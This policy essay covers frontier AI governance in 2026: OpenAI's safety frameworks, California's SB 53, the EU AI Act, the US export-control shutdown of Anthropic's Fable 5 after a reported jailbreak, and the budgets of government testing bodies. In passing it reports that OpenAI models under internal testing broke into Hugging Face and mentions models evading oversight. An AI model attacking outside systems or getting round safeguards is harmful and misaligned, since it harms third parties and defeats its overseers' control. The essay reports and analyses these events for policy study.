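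Not every change weakened the policy. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the update set stronger requirements for deciding when a risk has been reduced enough, and it began publishing reports on its safeguards as well as on its models' abilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an otherwise critical forum post, found the new version clearer and much better on the danger of misaligned models inside the company. Its main complaint was that OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

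OpenAI then left the policy unchanged while the models improved. It had promised to review the policy at least once a year and to update it before any model reached Critical, its highest level of danger. In August 2026 it said that a coming model, Astra, might be at that level in cybersecurity. On 1 September it confirmed this in *Path to Astra*, saying that with the right tools the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Not For Private Gain points out that the policy was still the April 2025 text and contained no safeguards for a Critical model, so OpenAI had to devise them when it already needed them.

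OpenAI responded by pausing some training and testing, and announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was strengthening its monitoring and security. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing power. A company that wanted only to look careful could have chosen something cheaper. But the model of Maxwell and colleagues would predict stronger voluntary measures at this point, because an AI that breaks into another company makes it much easier to campaign for a law. We therefore cannot tell from this episode whether the voluntary policy worked by itself or because a law was possible.

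A similar doubt applies to the changes of April 2025. They came about three months after President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which reduced the threat of federal regulation. A reduced threat should lead to weaker promises, but so should stronger competition, and the clause about rivals suggests that OpenAI was thinking about competition.

### When a voluntary framework becomes law

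California and the European Union regulated AI developers even though voluntary safety policies already existed, and their rules build on those policies. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. Not For Private Gain explains that a developer faces penalties if it breaks its own published framework. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, also calls for a safety and security framework and, according to CIO Dive, technical documentation that EU officials can review.

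OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy both sets of rules, credits METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, with first proposing such policies. The proposal became common practice among companies and then a legal duty, much as voluntary screening by DNA companies became US policy. This is the opposite of crowding out, as Dana and Nadler's result would lead one to expect when a law copies existing practice.

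But the law's effect depends on what the company puts in the framework. Instead of submitting the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, which it designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". The table compares the two, drawing partly on Not For Private Gain's analysis.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
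| --- | --- | --- |
| Models that OpenAI uses only internally | Covered | Covered in some cases, for risks from evading oversight |
| A model too dangerous for existing safeguards | OpenAI stops developing it further once it is Critical | OpenAI does not release it until safeguards make the risk acceptable |
| Outside experts | Test models and try to break the safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
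| OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group | Determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards suffice | Makes recommendations |
| Manipulation of public opinion | Not tracked | Covered, but the approach is "exploratory" |
| Penalties under SB 53 for a breach | No | Yes |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company can safely ignore, is stricter on most points than its newer legal framework, which a state can enforce. Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework "watered-down" and takes this as a reason to doubt that OpenAI is committed to the rest of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) had already said, when it published the newer framework, that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

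Both can be right. Any company would be careful about what it puts in a document that can get it fined. Suppose a developer plans to bring in outside testers for every model but knows that it will sometimes run out of time. In a voluntary policy, it can write "we will" and apologise for the exceptions. Under SB 53, each exception could bring a penalty, so its lawyers write "we may". The developer may test just as often as it would have under the voluntary policy, but it has made a weaker enforceable promise.

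The most important difference is the coverage of internal models, because the attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was still testing. California could argue that those models were evading oversight and that the narrow exception applied. OpenAI could answer that the framework it filed was largely about released models. If OpenAI had filed the Preparedness Framework instead, the two sides would have had less to argue about.

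The legal document is weaker only in parts. It again covers manipulation (which OpenAI dropped from its own list in 2025), along with influence operations and election interference. OpenAI admits that it has only begun to assess this risk and prefers to watch for misuse after release, so the restored promise doesn't yet do much. But a state or the EU can object if OpenAI drops it again. The document also covers risks of severe harm in general, including a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and it sets tiers of danger for loss of control as well as for cyberattacks and weapons.

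California's law sets a minimum standard that is lower than OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework but harder for the company to remove. This is an improvement as long as OpenAI keeps using the framework. However, a company under pressure could let its voluntary standard lapse and truthfully say that it complies with the law. Legislators could reduce that risk by specifying more of the requirements themselves, for instance by mandating outside testing and full coverage of internal models. California left much of this to the developers, who know more about their models than legislators do but also have more to gain from lenient rules.

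### Has it happened with AI?

The evidence makes it plausible that private rules could crowd out public ones in AI, but doesn't show that this has happened. The officials who negotiated the White House commitments remained interested in regulation. Within months, in October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order with mandatory requirements. Trump later rescinded the order, while the commitments remained in place. In this case, a change of government weakened the public rules.

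California offers the most suggestive evidence that private rules weaken the demand for public ones. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required audits, reporting and a way to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later SB 53, a milder bill that builds on what leading developers already did, became law. This is what we would expect from the two sets of experiments if their results carry over to AI. But the companies also lobbied, and a governor might well prefer the milder bill even if no developer had written a safety policy. Two bills in one state are too few to separate these explanations.

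A better test would repeat the experiment of Malhotra and colleagues with AI developers in place of polluters. Only some of the voters and legislators would read about the companies' safety policies before saying which laws they supported. The choices should include a law that copies the policies and one that goes well beyond them, since support for the two may differ. Some participants should also learn how well companies had kept their earlier promises. If support for the stricter law recovered once people learned that the average score was 53%, publishing compliance scores would be an easy remedy.

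Leicht's argument concerns what a government learns over several years, so a survey could not test it. A test would have to compare agencies that examine models themselves with agencies that leave the work to private bodies, and see which could recognise a dangerous model sooner. His concern is worth taking seriously even without such evidence, because expertise a government failed to develop would be slow to build later. A legislature that was too easily satisfied with private rules can pass a law within months of an accident, but it cannot produce experienced inspectors in that time.

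## How fast governments have acted on frontier AI

The problem of when to regulate a technology is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it as a dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can still change its course cheaply, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. Once the harm is plain, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The American law professor Gary Marchant later described a simpler "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than the law.

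Passing laws faster would help with Marchant's problem, that law lags behind technology, but not with Collingridge's, that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act contained no rules for general-purpose models. If the EU had passed that draft within 18 months, just before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the law would have hardly touched frontier developers.

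Governments can also act without passing a new law. An agency can make rules under an existing statute, usually after consulting the public. An official can use an existing power to issue an emergency order to a single company, with immediate effect. Governments have tried all of these on frontier AI, taking from about a day to more than five years.

### Statutes

The table counts the months from a measure's formal proposal to the date when a government can enforce it.

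| Measure | Proposed | Became law | Enforceable from | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2024 | August 2026 | 63 |
| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | August 2024 | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 79 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems inside regulated products | April 2021 | August 2024 | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 87 |
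| California's SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Never | None |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| Great American AI Act (US House draft) | June 2026 | Not enacted | Not enacted | None |
| US Senate bill on catastrophic risks | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Not enacted | Not enacted | None |

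The EU took 39 months to bring the AI Act into force, and began enforcing it against the makers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). According to Gao, those companies had already had duties under the act for a year, but the Commission could not enforce them (*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 2026). The Commission can now demand documents, examine models and order a company to fix a problem. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

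The powers took effect 12 days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. National governments were further behind. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the August 2025 deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact for enforcement.

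The EU took eight months to postpone the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, compared with 39 months for the act itself. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the first of those rules would have applied. An amendment is easier to pass than a new law, and this one also contained new bans, including one on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The postponed rules mostly concern particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, so the delay did little for frontier developers.

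California's delay came mostly from a disagreement between the governor and the legislature about what the law should require, which faster procedure would not have settled. The legislature passed SB 1047 less than seven months after its introduction, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He asked a group of experts for advice, their report influenced SB 53, and he signed that bill exactly a year after the veto. In the extra year, the state gained some of the knowledge that Collingridge thought early regulators lack, though people who preferred SB 1047 may reasonably think this did not justify the veto.

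New York's legislature was quicker still, passing the RAISE Act in June 2025, about three months after its introduction. The act requires large developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

AI models got much better at mathematics while New York's law was waiting to take effect. In July 2025, a month after the legislature's vote, the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of its mathematics benchmark, and the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, 14 months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The law will take effect 18 months after the legislature's vote.

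The comparison has limits, because mathematical skill is not the same as danger, and a duty to report serious incidents stays relevant as models improve. The gap would matter much more for a law that listed specific tests a model had to pass. If a legislature had chosen this benchmark as a warning sign in July 2025, the benchmark would have become useless for that purpose before the law took effect.

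Congress has been slower than either state. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a draft released on 4 June 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were discussing a power to block the release of unsafe models, and that developers could challenge a block in court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, had cancelled a session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Neither proposal had become law by the autumn, four years after ChatGPT's release.

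The House draft would also bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, an example of federal preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws. That is four times as long as California and New York, which have moved faster than Congress, each took to get from a bill to a signature (about nine months). The draft's sponsors can reply that it would make the states' main safety requirements national, that state attorneys general could still enforce them, and that states could still regulate how people use AI. But if a new danger arose in how developers train or test their models, the country would have to wait for Congress to address it.

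### Rules made under a statute

An agency that already has the power to make rules can avoid most of these delays. China's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and final ones in July. They took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after ChatGPT came out. But the rules dealt largely with the content chatbots produce, and a one-party state does not need the support of an opposition.

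The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a closer parallel for other democracies. The AI Act left the details of model safety to this code, which independent experts drafted in nine months, from autumn 2024 to July 2025. They missed the act's deadline by about two months, but a legislature might have debated the same rules for years.

Delegation of this kind is the best reply to the claim that law cannot keep up. A legislature can set the aim, such as reducing the risk of a catastrophe, and let an agency update the details as the technology changes. Under the AI Act, for instance, a model faces the strictest rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new act. California delegated less. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, but the legislature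 must adopt them before they take effect.

Delegating technical details can keep a law flexible, but it only helps if the people given the task finish it. The Commission postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because European standards bodies had not completed the technical standards on time.

Agencies can also withdraw rules as quickly as they make them. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that extended export controls to the weights of the most advanced models. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*. Companies had not yet had to comply with it. A year later, the same administration used export law far more aggressively against an AI model, without a general rule.

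### The export controls of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a few companies access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, so that they could repair their own systems first. The Trump administration was drafting an executive order on such models, but officials disagreed about how strict it should be. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, reports that Trump postponed a signing ceremony in May because he feared such a policy would weaken America's technological edge. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), and the final version gave it 30.

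Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June. The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the models with the strongest hacking abilities. Under the framework, developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The order did not allow these provisions to be read as authority for a compulsory licence.

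On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as the new Mythos 5, which only a few partners received, but with stronger safeguards against hacking. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards, and had told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. He added that he was also worried about the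 hacking abilities of other companies' models. Axios reports that at least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, in any location, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company had switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Jassy's call.

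Ending the controls took much longer. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks ended on Tuesday without a deal. On 26 June, Commerce let some trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

By then, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time that the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and opened a limited preview on 26 June. About 20 partners had access, according to Stan's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (2026). After Commerce cleared the model, OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, according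 to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The request therefore delayed the general release by 13 days.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

Commerce could act within a day because it skipped notice-and-comment rulemaking and used a private "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence from then on (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

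Export law also applies inside the United States. Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A chip factory can follow this rule because it knows its engineers and can check their passports. An AI developer can usually tell which country a user is connecting from, but it cannot tell the user's citizenship.

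The order took effect immediately and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so switching the models off for everybody was the only sure way to comply. If 100,000 of a model's users were foreign nationals, a hurried identity check that caught 99% of them would still leave 1,000 with access, and each of them could put the company in breach. The order also covered Anthropic's own employees who are foreign nationals. Rozenshtein points out that controls of this kind could lock out the researchers who would have to fix the problem.

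Officials wanted Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5, but no statute gave them a straightforward power to demand either. Commerce instead used export law to restrict foreigners' access to the models, which in this case had the same effect. The danger had little to do with nationality, since an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one.

Commerce may not have had even that power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that in three advisory opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the department did not treat remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought Commerce lacked the power. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera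 and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer sued to overturn the order, but the controls ended after 18 days, and courts seldom settle a new legal question that quickly.

### Was it too fast?

Many critics accept that a government should be able to stop a dangerous model but object to how the US government acted here. Anthropic took that position on the night of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which supported a power to block unsafe releases through a clear and fair statutory process. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* says the directive imposed the compulsory clearance that the executive order had disclaimed ten days earlier, with even less process than the voluntary framework.

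The government followed little process, and the order's testing procedure did not exist yet. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that no other department had formally reviewed the letter and that none had to (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that a phone call had prompted it and said that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models.

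The public evidence suggests that the jailbreak was less serious than officials feared. Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker ones could find the same software flaws. One flaw had come with a demonstration of how to exploit it, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce that too. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion. By contrast, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon usable, but the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders check this.

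However, officials had to decide before most of this testing was done. Stopping a safe model would deprive customers of it for a few weeks, including those who used it to defend their own systems, but leaving a dangerous one running could let attackers do irreversible damage. It can make sense to stop a model first and investigate afterwards, even on weak evidence, as long as the stop is short and someone has decided beforehand how it will end. Nobody had decided that in June 2026, when Anthropic did not know what standard its safeguards had to meet. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that even at the end it was unclear what changes had satisfied the Commerce Department.

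Anthropic has since described the main change, a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The government had made a frontier developer change a product it was already selling, against the company's wishes, and no nonprofit board or trust is publicly known to have done that. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the change removed an ability that anyone could still get from other models.

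Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation. He told Politico, in remarks quoted by PYMNTS, that officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed, and that approvals became "almost vibes-based". Sacks and others who had resisted regulation wanted to avoid burdening companies with rules, but the improvised order in June left Anthropic without its best products for almost three weeks. A slower, more routine rule issued in the spring might well have done the company less harm.

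The government handled GPT-5.6 better two weeks later. It examined the model before launch rather than after, and nobody lost a product they were already using. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with officials and called the government's technical abilities impressive, though he had good reason to be polite. OpenAI had written in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default.

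OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its best models overnight. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process. The government can therefore delay a release quickly, but only if the officials in office want to. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, roughly on time, but did not publish it.

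This speed is also possible only with some models. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in under five hours because the model ran on computers it controlled or could cut off. A government order cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, compares the order to the US government's attempt in the 1990s to treat strong encryption as a munition, which it largely gave up in 1996 because it could not contain published mathematics. Cody's conclusion that controls on code are unworkable is right about open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that compete with American products, but it goes too far for a model on a company's own servers, since this control took effect.

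### Were companies any faster?

Supporters of private governance say that companies act faster than governments. That is fair in engineering, where few agencies could reorganise as quickly as Anthropic did before it launched Fable 5. In the month before the launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards, and it built the new filter in less than three weeks.

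Companies have been much slower to agree on rules. Anthropic had said at the launch that probably no model could be completely protected against jailbreaks, yet it acknowledged after the shutdown that the industry had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. If one had existed on 11 June, Amazon could have told Bessent whether its finding was a minor flaw or an emergency. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting such a standard only after the government intervened. Their proposal, which required no discovery made after 2025, scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

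OpenAI was slow too, to update its safety policy and to notice that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The government, by comparison, issued a legal order about a day after Jassy's warning.

These delays, like California's veto and the long negotiations in Brussels, involved measures that needed acceptance from people with different interests. Some of those people gain from waiting, so a shared standard or a statute takes longer than steps one person can take alone, such as an engineer adding a filter or an official signing a letter. Private governance has the same problem when it has to bind rivals.

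Governments have shown that they can stop a model quickly, at least when it runs on the servers of a company within their jurisdiction, but they have been slow to decide in advance when they should do so. The US stopped a model within a day using a law written for other purposes, and Congress has yet to replace that law with one written for AI. The EU took 63 months to give the Commission the power to restrict unsafe models, but the Commission can now use that power without new legislation.

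## What government testing bodies can see and do

An official who can stop a model within a day needs to know which model to stop. In the United States, finding that out is mainly the job of CAISI, part of the Commerce Department. Britain has the AI Security Institute, a directorate of its technology ministry. The EU has the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to the Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*, President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI's official name thus became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

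### How a government tests a model

The US government tests cars by crashing them into walls with dummies inside. It then publishes the data and sets national safety standards, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes. A regulator can get a car without the maker's help, but an unreleased AI model usually exists only on computers that its developer controls, so the regulator needs the developer to provide access before it can test the model.

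In the United States and Britain, access depends on the developer's consent. CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works through voluntary agreements with companies, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Open-weight models are the exception because anyone can download them. For example, CAISI did not need permission to test models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

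Some tests need only the access a customer has. Others need the model's weights, so the tester has to run the model on its own machines and protect it from foreign spies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* warns that unless CAISI has a sufficiently secure facility, hosting weights would carry an unacceptable risk of theft.

According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, testers have to try many set-ups to find out the most a model can do, because its results depend increasingly on the software and tools around it. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning. The model may have solved a problem by trying every possibility, or failed because the question was faulty, and testers can't tell this from the score alone.

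The testers then give the developer their findings and may publish them. In the United States and Britain, the developer decides what to do next.

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can the law force a developer to give access? | No | No | Yes, the Commission can demand documents and examine a model |
| Must a release wait for the test? | No | No | No |
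| What can the body do about a bad result? | Recommend changes | Recommend changes | The Commission can order a fix, restrict the model's sale or impose a fine |

The EU has by far the strongest legal position, but its enforcement powers are only a few months old. Its power to examine models is also useful only if someone knows which models to examine.

### What the testers have to spend

Congress has given CAISI $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, raised the total for 2026 to about $15 million. The loan period has since ended, which is presumably why ABC News put the budget at $10 million in November.

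In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the UK institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News later put CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the UK institute's. Excluding the loan, both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year.

The gap is about to widen. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October, worth $161 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If spread over three years, that would add more than $50 million a year, about five times CAISI's appropriation.

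Both budgets are tiny compared with a developer's. Anthropic has committed $70.7 billion, mostly to computing, for the year from the end of September 2026, which is about $8 million an hour. At that rate, CAISI's annual appropriation would last an hour and a quarter, and the British budget would last ten or eleven hours.

The comparison exaggerates the testers' disadvantage, because running a finished model costs far less than training one. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that a government testing cluster would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, while xAI's Colossus had 200,000. Staffing limits the testers more than computing does. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million pays for fewer than 30 people, even if CAISI spends nothing on computers.

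### CAISI's year

CAISI had trouble in 2026 despite its skilled staff. Transformer reports that it is widely seen as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety in July was Paul Christiano, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI and has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

CAISI's leadership kept changing. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. He was still doing both jobs in November.

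The public also lost access to information about CAISI's work. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The executive order of 2 June had given the job of developing classified tests of hacking ability to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA.

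Some secrecy may be justified, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help attackers. The NSA also knows more about hacking than a standards agency does. In a letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) accepted the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. The office noted that CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in models they might otherwise have adopted. Secrecy also makes the government's decisions harder to check. If CAISI had published its assessment of Fable 5, outsiders could have compared it with Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same things.

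The halt does not cover everything CAISI writes. In November it asked for comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability, for instance to make a weapon, a person gains from using a model. So CAISI could still advise others on how to test a model while it withheld its own results.

The June export controls on Anthropic's models showed how little influence those results had. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president, including the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic only on the following Monday, after the models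 had gone offline. CAISI also played only a minor role in the decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6.

No law required any of these officials to consult CAISI, wait for its results or explain why they disagreed, and developers have no legal duty to act on what it finds. A better test would therefore have made little difference.

The administration may be trying to bring the testers closer to White House decision-makers. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan to have three senior CAISI officials report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. By November, former officials had told The Associated Press that staff already reported to the White House informally. The arrangement could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money, but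 critics fear that the White House would alter or bury unwelcome findings. In September, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but as of early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

### Why the British institute has more influence

The UK institute cannot compel developers to do anything either, so legal authority does not explain why it has done better than CAISI. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British testers found and none that CAISI found. Developers have good reason to welcome such findings because they can fix flaws before customers or criminals discover them.

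The institute also has influence within government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who argued in 2018 that companies should take the lead on AI governance, now also advises the prime minister on AI. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had the institute publish a briefing letter it had written to him. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham repeated the institute's conclusions to a parliamentary committee the same day, announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and promised to seek an international agreement.

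According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the prime minister asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations. He did not order them to change anything. There is no public case of the institute stopping a release that a developer badly wanted. Its influence on ministers also depends on who they are, and a later prime minister could ignore it as easily as the White House ignored CAISI.

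Even so, a testing body without power can give useful warning. The AI Security Institute found that recent Chinese open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability today, hospitals and banks may have only four months to prepare before anyone can download a model with a similar ability. The institute's testing cannot lengthen that period, but nobody would know when it had begun without testing.

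### What enough capacity would cost

Proposals for CAISI range from twice its present appropriation to 85 times as much.

| Plan or estimate | Cost a year |
| --- | --- |
| Present appropriation | $10 million |
| H.R. 9363, a House bill to give CAISI a basis in law | $20 million |
| Institute for Progress, limited version | $26 million |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |
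| Institute for Progress, fully equipped version | $84 million |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million |
| Same share of the national budget as Britain spends | $850 million |

The limited version would run basic tests on new American and foreign models and help officials better understand the main dangers. The equipped version could carry out everything in the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan that concerns readiness for advanced AI. The Federation's range covers 80 to 150 technical staff, and its set-up cost includes a computing facility secure enough to hold model weights that foreign governments want to steal. That facility would take a long time to build, so the government would have to commission it well in advance.

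The $84 million figure does not seem inflated, even though both groups want a bigger agency and might be expected to estimate high. It is close to what Britain already spends, and the Institute for Progress notes that it is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. The institute's estimate also does not assume that CAISI would match industry pay.

Funding on this scale has some support in both parties. Jay Obernolte, who sponsors H.R. 9363, told a hearing in July that CAISI would need close to $100 million a year. He had proposed and then withdrawn an amendment for that amount. FedScoop reports that he thought nobody could yet know the exact need, while Transformer's sources attribute the withdrawal to a House rule that capped the sum at $20 million.

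Pay is the harder obstacle. The people who can test a frontier model could earn much more working for its developer, as Kratsios acknowledged at the same hearing. He hopes to attract them for limited "tours of duty". The Institute for Progress assumes a salary of about $195,000, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, with special pay categories for senior staff. Doubling the spending per person would halve the number of people CAISI could hire on the same budget. Special hiring rules, which OpenAI and others recommend, can speed up recruitment but do not by themselves close the pay gap with industry.

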